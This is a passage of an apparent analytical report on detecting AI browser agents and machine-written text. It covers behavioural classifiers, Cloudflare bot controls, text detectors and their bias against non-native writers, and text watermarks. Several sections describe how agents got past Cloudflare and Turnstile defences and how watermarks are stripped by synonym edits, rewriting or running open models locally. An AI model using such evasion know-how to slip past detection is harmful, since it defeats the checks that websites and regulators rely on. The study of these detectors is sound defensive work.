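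No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but only because the students used their own computers and the agents used the laboratory's. If Claude had run in a student's browser, its fingerprint would probably have matched the student's. The 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of whether browser properties can separate an agent from its user.

On new tasks, the behavioural classifier's F1 fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, so much of what it had learned was specific to the tasks it had seen. Adding browser properties recovered most of the drop, since a browser's fingerprint doesn't change with the task. But the agents' fingerprints largely reflected the machines they ran on, so browser properties would help less if the agents ran on other people's computers.

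Behaviour also takes time to observe. The behavioural classifier kept improving for about three minutes, roughly as long as most agents took to finish a task. With browser properties included, its performance levelled off after about one minute. A minute is soon enough to check a forum post before publishing it, because the visitor has to read the thread and write the post first, but it is often too late to stop an agent from reading a page.

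### A second behavioural test

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agents through seven test pages, 30 times each, and had 30 people visit the same pages. A classifier that used only behaviour identified every visitor correctly. Classifiers that used only network and header information were less accurate, at 77% for encrypted-connection details and 82% for request headers. A classifier that used the timing of requests reached 86%, but it recognised people less accurately than any of the agents.

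Part of the perfect score may come from the design of the test. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and just two agents clicked it. Four agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, while the human participants had instructions to complete all seven pages. The behavioural features included which pages a visitor had opened, so the classifier could have used the missing page as a clue. Such clues wouldn't exist on an ordinary shopping site.

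The two studies also report different behaviour from the same products. Wang and colleagues recorded ChatGPT Agent pasting its text and saw no continuous pointer movement from any agent. Kang and colleagues recorded the ChatGPT agent typing one character at a time and moving its pointer from one click to the next. OpenAI may have changed the product between the tests, or the two teams may have run it differently. A detector trained on one team's sessions might therefore not recognise the agent in the other's. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on new versions of the agents, and expect it to need regular updates.

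### How many agents Cloudflare caught

Wang and colleagues also tested two free Cloudflare controls that many websites already use. One blocks particular AI crawlers and assistants, and the other blocks AI bots in general. When the seven agents repeated the tasks with both controls on, Cloudflare stopped Manus, but the other six finished.

Even that one success probably had little to do with behaviour, because Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots and identifies itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude and Comet kept working in the local browser. ChatGPT Agent also finished its tasks, even though Cloudflare blocked some of its requests.

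*FP-Agent*'s own classifier detected all seven, but the comparison favours it because the classifier was trained on the same agents doing the same tasks. Cloudflare's controls have to work on millions of sites, including for agents nobody has studied, without turning away many people. The test also didn't include Cloudflare's paid bot management.

Fayolle and colleagues set up ten test sites, protecting nine with a wider range of defences and leaving one unprotected. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, got past every defence. Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode, combined with its block on AI bots, let in most of the agents. It even let in the download tool cURL, which was not disguised. The researchers think this happened because the mode only challenges traffic from known data centres, and theirs came from a university. They say the paid versions offer more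 controls but use the same detection technology.

Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for the CAPTCHA, did better. It stopped all the simple download tools and conventional automation tools, as well as ChatGPT Agent, but most of the other agents got through. In these tests, a blocked visit didn't always mean the defence had detected an agent. Claude for Chrome refused 20 times to solve one of the CAPTCHAs, citing its safety rules, and the researchers counted those visits as blocked.

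### Detectors that had never seen an agent

A detector in use will sooner or later meet an agent that was not in its training data. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, a study led from the Technical University of Munich, show what can happen then. They trained four detectors to separate people from conventional bots, and then gave them 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome:

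| Type of detector | Agent sessions classified as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 39.1% |
| Transformer (SAINT) | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

The researchers then added agents to the training data as a third class. They tested three types of model on ten random divisions of the data, and in all 30 runs the models distinguished agents from people and bots without error.

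Three of the four two-class detectors probably failed mainly because their training data contained no agents. Choudhary and colleagues instead blame the lack of a label for agents, but XGBoost had the same two labels and caught every agent. The researchers also concede that a two-class detector would classify agents as bots if its training data labelled them that way.

A third label is still useful to a website that wants to treat agents differently from ordinary scripts. *Proof-of-Agentness* (October 2026) addresses whether an automated client is an agent or a script, which is a separate question from whether the visitor is human.

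The Munich results don't settle the question about scripts, because the detector could find every agent from signs of Playwright, the tool through which Claude controlled the browser. Two features were enough, how often the pointer moved and how much the length of clicks varied. Playwright doesn't produce the dense stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. The researchers had expected an agent to show the rhythm of a language model, pausing to choose its next step and then acting in a burst. They designed four features to measure this, but could remove all four without missing a single agent.

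A script without a language model would probably leave the same traces if it also ran through Playwright. The study could not test this because the researchers generated its 5,000 bot examples from statistical distributions they chose themselves, rather than recording real bots.

A search for single features that could find every agent turned up one that seemed to work, but the classifier based on it labelled all the people and bots as agents too. The test had equal numbers of agents, people and bots, so only a third of the labels were right. High sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that a detector works unless its false positive rate is also reported.

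People and agents also did different tasks in this study. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, without typing or scrolling, while Claude filled in forms, read Wikipedia and logged in to websites. A classifier could have learned to tell the tasks apart instead of telling people from agents. Choudhary and colleagues checked for this by removing the features most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed, and the classifier still detected every agent.

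The check helps, but the researchers kept the rate of pointer movement as one of the features. Someone solving a visual puzzle moves the mouse much more than someone reading an encyclopedia article, so the human readers might have looked more like the agents. The researchers recommend a test in which people do the agents' tasks, which is the only kind that could rule this out.

The detector still caught all 1,274 sessions that were altered to make the agent's movements and timing look more human. But those sessions all ran through Playwright, and agents can change the traits this kind of detection depends on.

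### What an error-free test can show

The false positive rate is the most important measure for the people a screening regime is meant to exempt. In *FP-Agent*, the classifier that used both browser and behavioural evidence made no errors on its test set, but that set contained only about 109 human sessions (20% of 546).

Suppose the true false positive rate is *p*. If the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* human sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still produce an error-free test at least 5% of the time is

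*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 109 human sessions it gives an upper limit of 3/109, so a detector that wrongly flags about one human session in 36 could still have passed this test without an error. Showing with the same confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% would have taken about 3,000 human sessions without a mistake.

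The exact formula gives these limits for the four studies:

| Study | Human sessions in the test | Highest false positive rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | about 154 in each run | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | about 109 | 2.7% |
| Kang and colleagues | 30 | 9.5% |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 8 in each run | 31% |

Testing the same sessions again adds less evidence than testing new ones. Choudhary and colleagues report that their detectors missed no agents in 22,990 predictions, and calculate from this that the detection rate is at least 99.98%. But those predictions came from ten models classifying the same 2,299 sessions. If each session is counted once, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.13% on the miss rate, eight times the limit from their interval.

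The limit for *FP-Agent* is also optimistic because each student did each task several times, so the human sessions were not independent. If errors depend mainly on the person, the effective sample size is at most 56, the number of students, and the limit rises to about 5%.

Wang and colleagues say that they split the data 80–20, but not whether the same students appeared in both training and testing. If they divided the sessions at random, most students had sessions in both sets, and the classifier could have learned to recognise those particular students. This would have been easy, since the 56 students had 57 different browser fingerprints between them. A stricter test would keep all of a student's sessions in one set. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem because each participant contributed one session, but all 30 used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers.

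Privacy measures may have helped the *FP-Agent* classifier as well. The students used a separate version of the website that disabled some scripts that collect identifying information. If that left certain fields empty only for students, the classifier could have recognised them by those empty fields.

The people most likely to resemble agents are largely missing from these studies. The most informative behavioural feature in *FP-Agent* was whether the visitor pasted text, but people paste too, and a password manager can fill in a form without a keystroke. Someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability may never move a pointer, and phones don't have one. Data from undergraduates at their own computers tell us little about how often a detector would flag such users. None of the four studies reports a false positive rate for people who rely on assistive technology.

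Behavioural detection also reduces the privacy of people it classifies correctly. To find agents, a website has to record how everyone types, scrolls and moves the pointer, even under a regime meant to leave human communication alone. These habits can identify individuals. Kang and colleagues cite research on 150,000 users in which a minute of browsing was enough to remove 78–85% of a person's anonymity.

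It would also work only where there is a web page to monitor. An email carries no record of keystrokes or pointer movements, so its recipient has little evidence except the text.

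## Detecting machine-written text

A text detector scores a piece of writing, and whoever runs it treats anything that scores above a threshold as machine-made. The best detectors of 2026 make very few mistakes on several hundred words of English that a model wrote outright. They do worse on short messages and on text that a model only edited, and much less is known about how they perform in other languages.

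### How detectors work

One family of detectors measures how predictable a text is. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and usually picks one to which it gives a high probability. The detector runs the finished text through a language model of its own and records the probability *p*ᵢ that this model gave each token, based on the tokens before it. It then averages over the *n* tokens, often in the form of the perplexity

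PP = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. If the model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, meaning the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices between four equally likely tokens. For more surprising words, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the perplexity is 100. Log-likelihood detectors use the average log-probability of the tokens, log-rank detectors use each token's position in the model's list of candidates, and Binoculars compares perplexity across two models. These detectors don't need to be trained on labelled examples.

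The other family consists of classifiers trained on texts labelled as human or machine-made. A classifier can use any feature that separates the two labels, including accidental ones such as a difference in topic. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers of this kind, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies within a text. Pangram's developers say they reduce false positives by repeatedly training the classifier on human texts that are hard for it to classify.

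A third method is to ask a general-purpose model. In May 2026 many people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a story it had published. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Granta was only a few months early, because the latest models detect AI text about as well as the best classifiers. All three methods work without the developer's help, unlike a watermark test, which looks for a pattern the developer planted.

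### The best any detector could do

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine text. This is the largest possible difference, over all tests anyone could devise, between the share of machine texts that a test flags and the share of human texts that it flags. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if a perfect test exists. It follows that, for any detector and any threshold,

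sensitivity ≤ false positive rate + TV.

As the threshold moves, the sensitivity and the false positive rate trace out a curve, known as the ROC curve. The area under it (AUROC) is the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5. If *x* is the false positive rate, the sensitivity can't be higher than *x* + TV, or higher than 1. Adding up the area under that limit gives

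AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(*x* + TV, 1) d*x* = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The first inequality is more useful to a screener than the area because it shows that a detector flagging 1% of human texts could catch at most 21% of machine texts.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, but the prediction that detection will get harder also assumes that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues concede that the true TV is hard to measure, but offer two experiments. In one, they trained small neural networks to imitate artificial three-token sequences, and the larger networks matched the original distribution more closely. In the other, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, so that there were few enough possible sequences to count, and found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer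 to web text.

Sorting words into groups can only hide differences, so the second experiment may understate the true distances. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 only to continue web text. Developers now train models further to be helpful assistants, which may make the models' writing less like people's.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reply that a detector can often examine more than one text. Suppose that a certain phrase appears in 60% of machine messages and 40% of human ones, so that a test for the phrase separates them by only 0.2. With 25 independent messages from each sender, a rule that flags anyone who uses the phrase in more than half of them would catch about 85% of machines and wrongly flag 15% of people. With 100 messages, the figures would be about 97% and 2%. In general, the distance between collections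 of *n* independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast:

TVₙ = 1 − exp(−*nI* + o(*n*)),

where *I* measures how much a single text reveals and o(*n*) is a remainder that matters less and less as *n* grows. In their result, the number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance means collecting about four times as many. They also trained a simple classifier on pairs of texts from the same source, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 for single texts to 0.97 for pairs.

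The reply holds only if human and machine text differ at least slightly and the detector has several texts from the same source. The basic version also assumes that the texts are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to sentences that depend on one another, as sentences on one topic do, but a detector then needs more sentences. More text also does not help a person whose ordinary style resembles a model's.

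The two results are compatible, and which one matters depends on how much text the screener can read. A forum with a year of an account's posts can use the method that Chakraborty and colleagues describe, provided a person and an agent haven't shared the account, but someone who receives one short message from a stranger can't. An operator could also spread its messages over many accounts, and pairwise pseudonyms would stop services from linking those accounts.

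### Several hundred words of English

In 2023 OpenAI released a classifier trained on text from 34 language models, but withdrew it the same year because of its low accuracy. In 2024 Dugan and colleagues published RAID, a large benchmark covering many models, subjects and evasion attempts. RAID's AI texts come from models that are now old, so *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID and 200 new texts from recent models. Both detectors classified every text correctly. By the rule of three, zero errors on 200 human texts are compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.5%.

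Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran a larger comparison. They took 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews and résumés, and had four models write a counterpart to each. Three of the detectors were commercial, and the fourth was an open classifier, based on a language model called RoBERTa, that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2. With every detector's threshold at 0.5, the results were:

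| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed very little because it flagged almost everything. Originality.ai missed 2.7% of the passages by Gemini 2.0 Flash but 37% of those by Claude Opus 4, so a detector's score on one company's model is a poor guide to its score on another's. Originality.ai did better in Jabarian and Imas's main results, missing at most 4.5%, because they chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages they tested it on. A screener would have to choose the threshold beforehand. Half of the human passages were excerpts from novels, which are not much like email.

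Epoch AI tested the three commercial products in the versions available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, half of them from a plain request and half in imitation of a particular author:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
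|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to catch, and each detector missed between 24% and 29% of them. Rewriting AI text to avoid detection can have a larger effect. In Jabarian and Imas's test, it made GPTZero miss about half or more of the passages in most genres, though Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages.

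The perfect scores on human text are weaker evidence than 495 passages would suggest, because the passages came from only 99 authors, five from each. Counting authors rather than passages, a false positive rate of 3% could still have produced no errors. Well-known authors are also a poor sample of the people whose messages a screening regime would check.

Desai and colleagues used by far the largest set of human texts. They pooled 24 public datasets and ran Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents that the researchers were confident people had written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. By the rule of three, Pangram's false positive rate on this kind of text is probably below about 0.03%.

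One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs. The detectors may have been trained on some of these public texts, so the team also tested them on 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in the study. The general-purpose models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classed as human. Nobody knows whether humans wrote all of those articles, so some of the flags may be correct.

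These results bear on the premise about TV because the first inequality implies that TV is at least the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, or about 0.97 here. The human and AI texts in these benchmarks are therefore almost as far apart as two distributions can be, even though some of the AI texts are recent. Detection has also improved as models have. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o scored 55% at telling human from AI prose, barely better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%. Epoch AI's imitations suggest that the distance is smaller when a model imitates a particular writer.

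Some people are also good at detecting machine-written text. Jenna Russell and colleagues recruited five people experienced with both generative AI and language, such as teachers and editors, and compared them with five automated detectors. eSchool News (2025) reports that Pangram, at 99.3%, was the only detector to beat each of the five people. Expert readers could help when somebody appeals a detector's verdict, but Jabarian and Imas note that there is far too much text for them to read it all.

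Using a general-purpose model as the detector creates a separate privacy problem. Desai and colleagues asked the same models who had written various human texts, without giving them a list of candidates or web access. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, and the usernames behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. If a regime used such a model to confirm that a message was human-written and therefore exempt, the model could often identify the writer as well.

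### Short messages

Most tests use passages of several hundred words, and a threshold that works on those can fail badly on a text message. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why for detectors that average a score over tokens. The average of a few tokens varies more than the average of many, just as ten coin flips are more likely than a thousand to come up 70% heads. More short human texts will therefore land above a threshold that suits long ones. If the typical human score stays the same at every length, a threshold with a false positive rate of α on texts of *n*₀ tokens has a rate of

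α(*n*) = 1 − Φ(*z* · √(*n*/*n*₀))

on texts of *n* tokens. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of 200-token texts would flag 5% of 100-token texts and 12% of 50-token texts.

Janga and Zhan tested this with Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, and with AI text from two small open models. They first set a threshold for Binoculars that was meant to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and used it at every length. Then they set a separate 5% threshold for each length:

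| Length in tokens | Human passages flagged, threshold from 200 tokens | AI passages caught, separate threshold for each length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 11% |
| 20 | 24% | 13% |
| 50 | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 19% | 29% |
| 200 | 7% | 59% |

Adjusting the threshold reduces the number of human texts wrongly flagged, but the detector then catches little machine-written text. With the log-likelihood detector, by contrast, short human texts looked less machine-like than long ones, because the model has little context for predicting the opening words of a text. A threshold set on 200-token passages flagged only 1% of human passages at 10 tokens. With a separate threshold for 10-token passages, the detector flagged 4.8% of the human passages and 3.7% of the AI ones, which is no better than chance.

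The researchers propose that a detector should return no verdict at text lengths where it catches too little of the AI text. If the minimum were 80%, none of the three detectors they tested would return a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. By their formula, the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens, or some 800 words, assuming that human and AI scores stayed as far apart as they were at 200 tokens.

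These detectors run on old, small language models, and commercial ones appear to do better. Jabarian and Imas tested commercial detectors on 160 human passages of under 50 words and an equal number from each of four AI models. Pangram flagged no human passages in most genres and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, and it missed few AI passages apart from some short news items. GPTZero also flagged few human passages but missed many more AI ones, and Originality.ai returned an error for some passages because they were too short. Pangram's results are encouraging, but 160 passages across six genres are too few to show that its false positive rate on short text is below 1%. The AI models are also more than a year old.

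### Edited text

Detectors are also less reliable when a person and a model both worked on a text. In Desai and colleagues' 860-document sample, the strongest general-purpose models classified 96–99% of fully AI-written texts as AI prose, but only 77–81% of texts in which a model had rewritten or polished a person's draft. The rate for ProseLens, a trained classifier, fell from 93% to 48%.

Part of this drop occurs because the benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose. In the lightest edits, the model changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram is designed to ignore small edits, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on these texts. Under the benchmarks' definition, a detector is wrong to label a spellchecked letter human, though most people would agree with that label.

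Several commercial detectors label such text "mixed", and a screener has to decide how to treat that label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on real university applications from before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled those essays as AI. Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted as AI. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels counted and less confident verdicts were also accepted. Screening everything labelled "mixed" would therefore catch more AI-assisted writing, but also many more people who used no AI.

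Sometimes a person writes every word of a text but gets the ideas from a model. A detector of AI prose should class such a text as human, and in tests by Desai and colleagues the best detectors nearly always did. The researchers also asked the models they tested to judge where the ideas came from. Fable 5.2 identified the AI ideas in 98% of these texts, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. A screener worried about machine persuasion might want to catch these texts, even though a person wrote and sent them.

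### Non-native writers and other languages

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and only two of the 91 were not flagged by any detector.

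Liang and colleagues attribute this to perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which are easier to predict, and the 18 essays that every detector flagged had especially low perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. This supports their explanation, though the editing also made those essays partly machine-written, which could also have led the detectors to flag them.

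The study was small, and its two groups differed in age and topic as well as language. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its own product showed a significant gap only on texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. If that is right, the bias would still affect most chat messages and many emails. The paper also mentions anecdotes of detectors and human readers mistaking autistic people's writing for AI.

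In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native authors, each in its original version and in a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. This let them compare two versions of the same document instead of different groups of writers. If a detector penalises non-native phrasing, it should flag the edited version less often.

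Detectors disagreed widely on documents from before ChatGPT. The log-rank detector flagged every original, while Binoculars flagged almost none. Editing by a native speaker lowered the share flagged by the MAGE classifier from 16.7% to 7.6%, as the bias explanation predicts. But it raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on predictability, from 25.2% to 31.6%, so such editing can evidently make a text more predictable as well as less.

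This confirms only part of the 2023 finding. Some detectors still flag many non-native writers, and those based on simple predictability perform worst. But non-native phrasing is not always the cause, and some detectors hardly flag these writers. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native authors, so they could not compare how often detectors flag each group. They tested no commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the company that supplied the edited documents.

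Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human documents in the study by Desai and colleagues as machine-written, which puts some limit on how biased it can be. If non-native writers had written a tenth of those documents, the false positive rate for that group would be below about 0.3%. But the overall result sets no such limit for a group that the benchmarks leave out. The most useful missing test would run current commercial detectors on short messages by native and non-native writers on the same subjects.

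Evidence on languages other than English is thinner. On a multilingual benchmark, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English AI texts, while an open detector caught 36%. Pangram wrongly flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before AI text became common, while the open detector flagged 1,593. But Desai and colleagues left all non-English text out of their false positive figures because they suspected that some of it was machine-translated. Janga and Zhan cite a finding that detectors using default thresholds wrongly flag short human texts in Kazakh.

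### Which conditions support low error rates

The evidence suggests that a current detector such as Pangram wrongly flags well under 1% of human text and misses little machine text when it reads several hundred words of undisguised English written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Submissions to a public consultation, long articles and product descriptions might often meet these conditions. The detector's operator would also need to check the threshold on the kind of text being screened. In Janga and Zhan's tests, one log-likelihood threshold for 50-token passages wrongly flagged 13% of Wikipedia text but 0.8% of news.

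Private conversation meets few of these conditions. Messages are short, many people write in a second language or accept a phone's suggestions, and an operator who wants to avoid screening has reason to disguise the text. A screener can still keep false positives low by setting a strict threshold or refusing to judge short messages, but most machine-written messages may then get through. An agent can also keep its messages short enough that the screener won't judge them.

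## Watermarks and the gap left by locally run open models

A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a matching test can find. The test's false positive rate can be calculated, and it should be about the same for a novelist as for someone writing in a second language, whereas detectors that judge style may treat some groups of writers worse than others. EU law has required AI companies to mark generated text since August 2026, and some have chosen watermarks. But in the usual method, the software that runs the model adds the watermark, so people who run a model on their own computers can leave it out.

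### How the test counts words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a scheme that much later work builds on. Before the model generates each token, the software feeds a secret key and the preceding text into a pseudorandom function, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list. The software then adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token and samples the next token as usual.

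Suppose "big" and "large" would fit a sentence equally well, and that "big" is green and "large" is red. With δ = 2, the odds of "big" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the model writes "big" 88% of the time. The watermark has little effect where only one word is right. A red word that had a 99.9% chance without the watermark still has a 99.3% chance with it. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than essays.

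The test needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists for each position and counts the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. If *G* of *T* tokens are green, the test computes

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)),

which *BiMark* (2025) calls a one-proportion *z*-test. It measures how many standard deviations the count lies above the expected value. With γ = 0.5, 130 green tokens out of 200 give *z* = 4.2, a score that unmarked text would reach less than once in 50,000 tries. A message with 16 green tokens out of 25 has almost the same share, but its *z* is only 1.4, and about one unmarked message in nine would do as well by luck.

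If the test requires *z* = 4 and 65% of the tokens are green, a message needs about 180 tokens, or some 130 words, to be detected. A 25-token message would need 23 green tokens to reach that threshold. Developers can mark short texts more strongly with a smaller green list and a larger δ, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that this makes the writing worse.

Mixing in human text also weakens the result. If someone adds 200 tokens of their own to the 200-token example, and half of the new tokens happen to be green, *z* falls from 4.2 to 3.0. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) makes the general point that the test needs a passage that is long enough and still close to what the model wrote.

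### SynthID-Text and its successors

Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, uses a tournament instead of coloured lists. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each match, it uses the key and the preceding few tokens to give both candidates a pseudorandom score, and the higher score wins. The last candidate left becomes the next token. To test a text, Google recomputes the scores and checks whether they are higher than chance would produce. Nature Asia describes two modes, one that makes the mark stronger but the writing slightly worse, and one that preserves quality.

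Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Google added SynthID-Text to its Gemini chatbots in 2024 and believes this was the first large-scale use of a text watermark. In a live trial, Google compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of marked and unmarked answers, using about 20 million responses. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and that raters who compared answers side by side saw none either. This is good evidence that a company can watermark a popular product without annoying its users, but the ratings don't measure how useful the watermark is for screening, which depends on how often Google could still recognise an answer after someone had shortened it, edited it and sent it on.

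Anthropic now uses a version of SynthID-Text in Claude. The mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not who used it or whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with marked documents. Anthropic replies that proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for a clear signal, but confirms that translations carry the mark, since Claude chooses every word. An immigrant's letter to a landlord would therefore be marked if Claude translated it.

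OpenAI published a watermark called textGrain in October 2026. Some earlier watermarks make a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time, because the key determines every choice. With textGrain, the developer limits how much of the model's unpredictability the watermark may use. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that the extra variety weakens the signal. According to Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token texts and 95% of 400-token texts.

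Those rates are no better than Pangram's on plain AI text in Epoch AI's test, which it achieved without a key, though the comparison is rough because the texts differed. The main attraction of a watermark is its predictable false positive rate rather than higher sensitivity.

### Removing a watermark by rewriting

Editing quickly weakens a watermark. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% cut it to 17%. Each new word can also spoil the signal at several later positions, because each token's score depends on the tokens before it.

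*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) proves, under two assumptions, that no watermark with a secret key can withstand every attacker. The attacker must be able to judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt, and to make small random changes that often preserve its quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) spells out a further condition, that a series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

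To remove a watermark, an attacker makes a small change to the text, keeps it if the answer is still good, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers and no longer depends on the watermarked text it started from. A test that rarely flags unmarked text will then rarely flag the edited text. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme.

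The assumptions are most plausible for ordinary prose, where many wordings are equally good. But a proof that the attack exists doesn't make it easy to carry out, and an attacker who requires high-quality text has fewer texts to move between. *Sandcastles in the Storm* calculates that requiring at least median quality roughly halves the attacker's maximum chance of success.

Most people would not need this attack, since another model can rewrite the whole text at once. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) says that the pattern practically disappears when someone runs the text through an open model on their own computer. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the mark and argues that the result may no longer count as AI-generated, but text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated.

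### What someone running an open model controls

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, only produce a probability for each possible next token. Separate code picks the token, and the Kirchenbauer and Google watermarks are part of that code. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine chooses this code, so they can leave the watermark out. They would also hold any key that signs their agent's requests, and could choose not to use it. No provider keeps records of their account or conversations.

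How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, four months would become nearly eight. The post adds that some private tests may have run the open models through third-party services that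 worsened their performance. Interconnects criticizes the usual comparisons for testing models in simple set-ups rather than in the software developers train them to use, which matters especially for agents.

These figures are for the largest open models, which few people can run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at four bits per parameter, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes of memory, more than forty times what a top consumer graphics card holds. The best model that fits on a home computer is at least as far behind the frontier as the best open model of any size, and probably much further.

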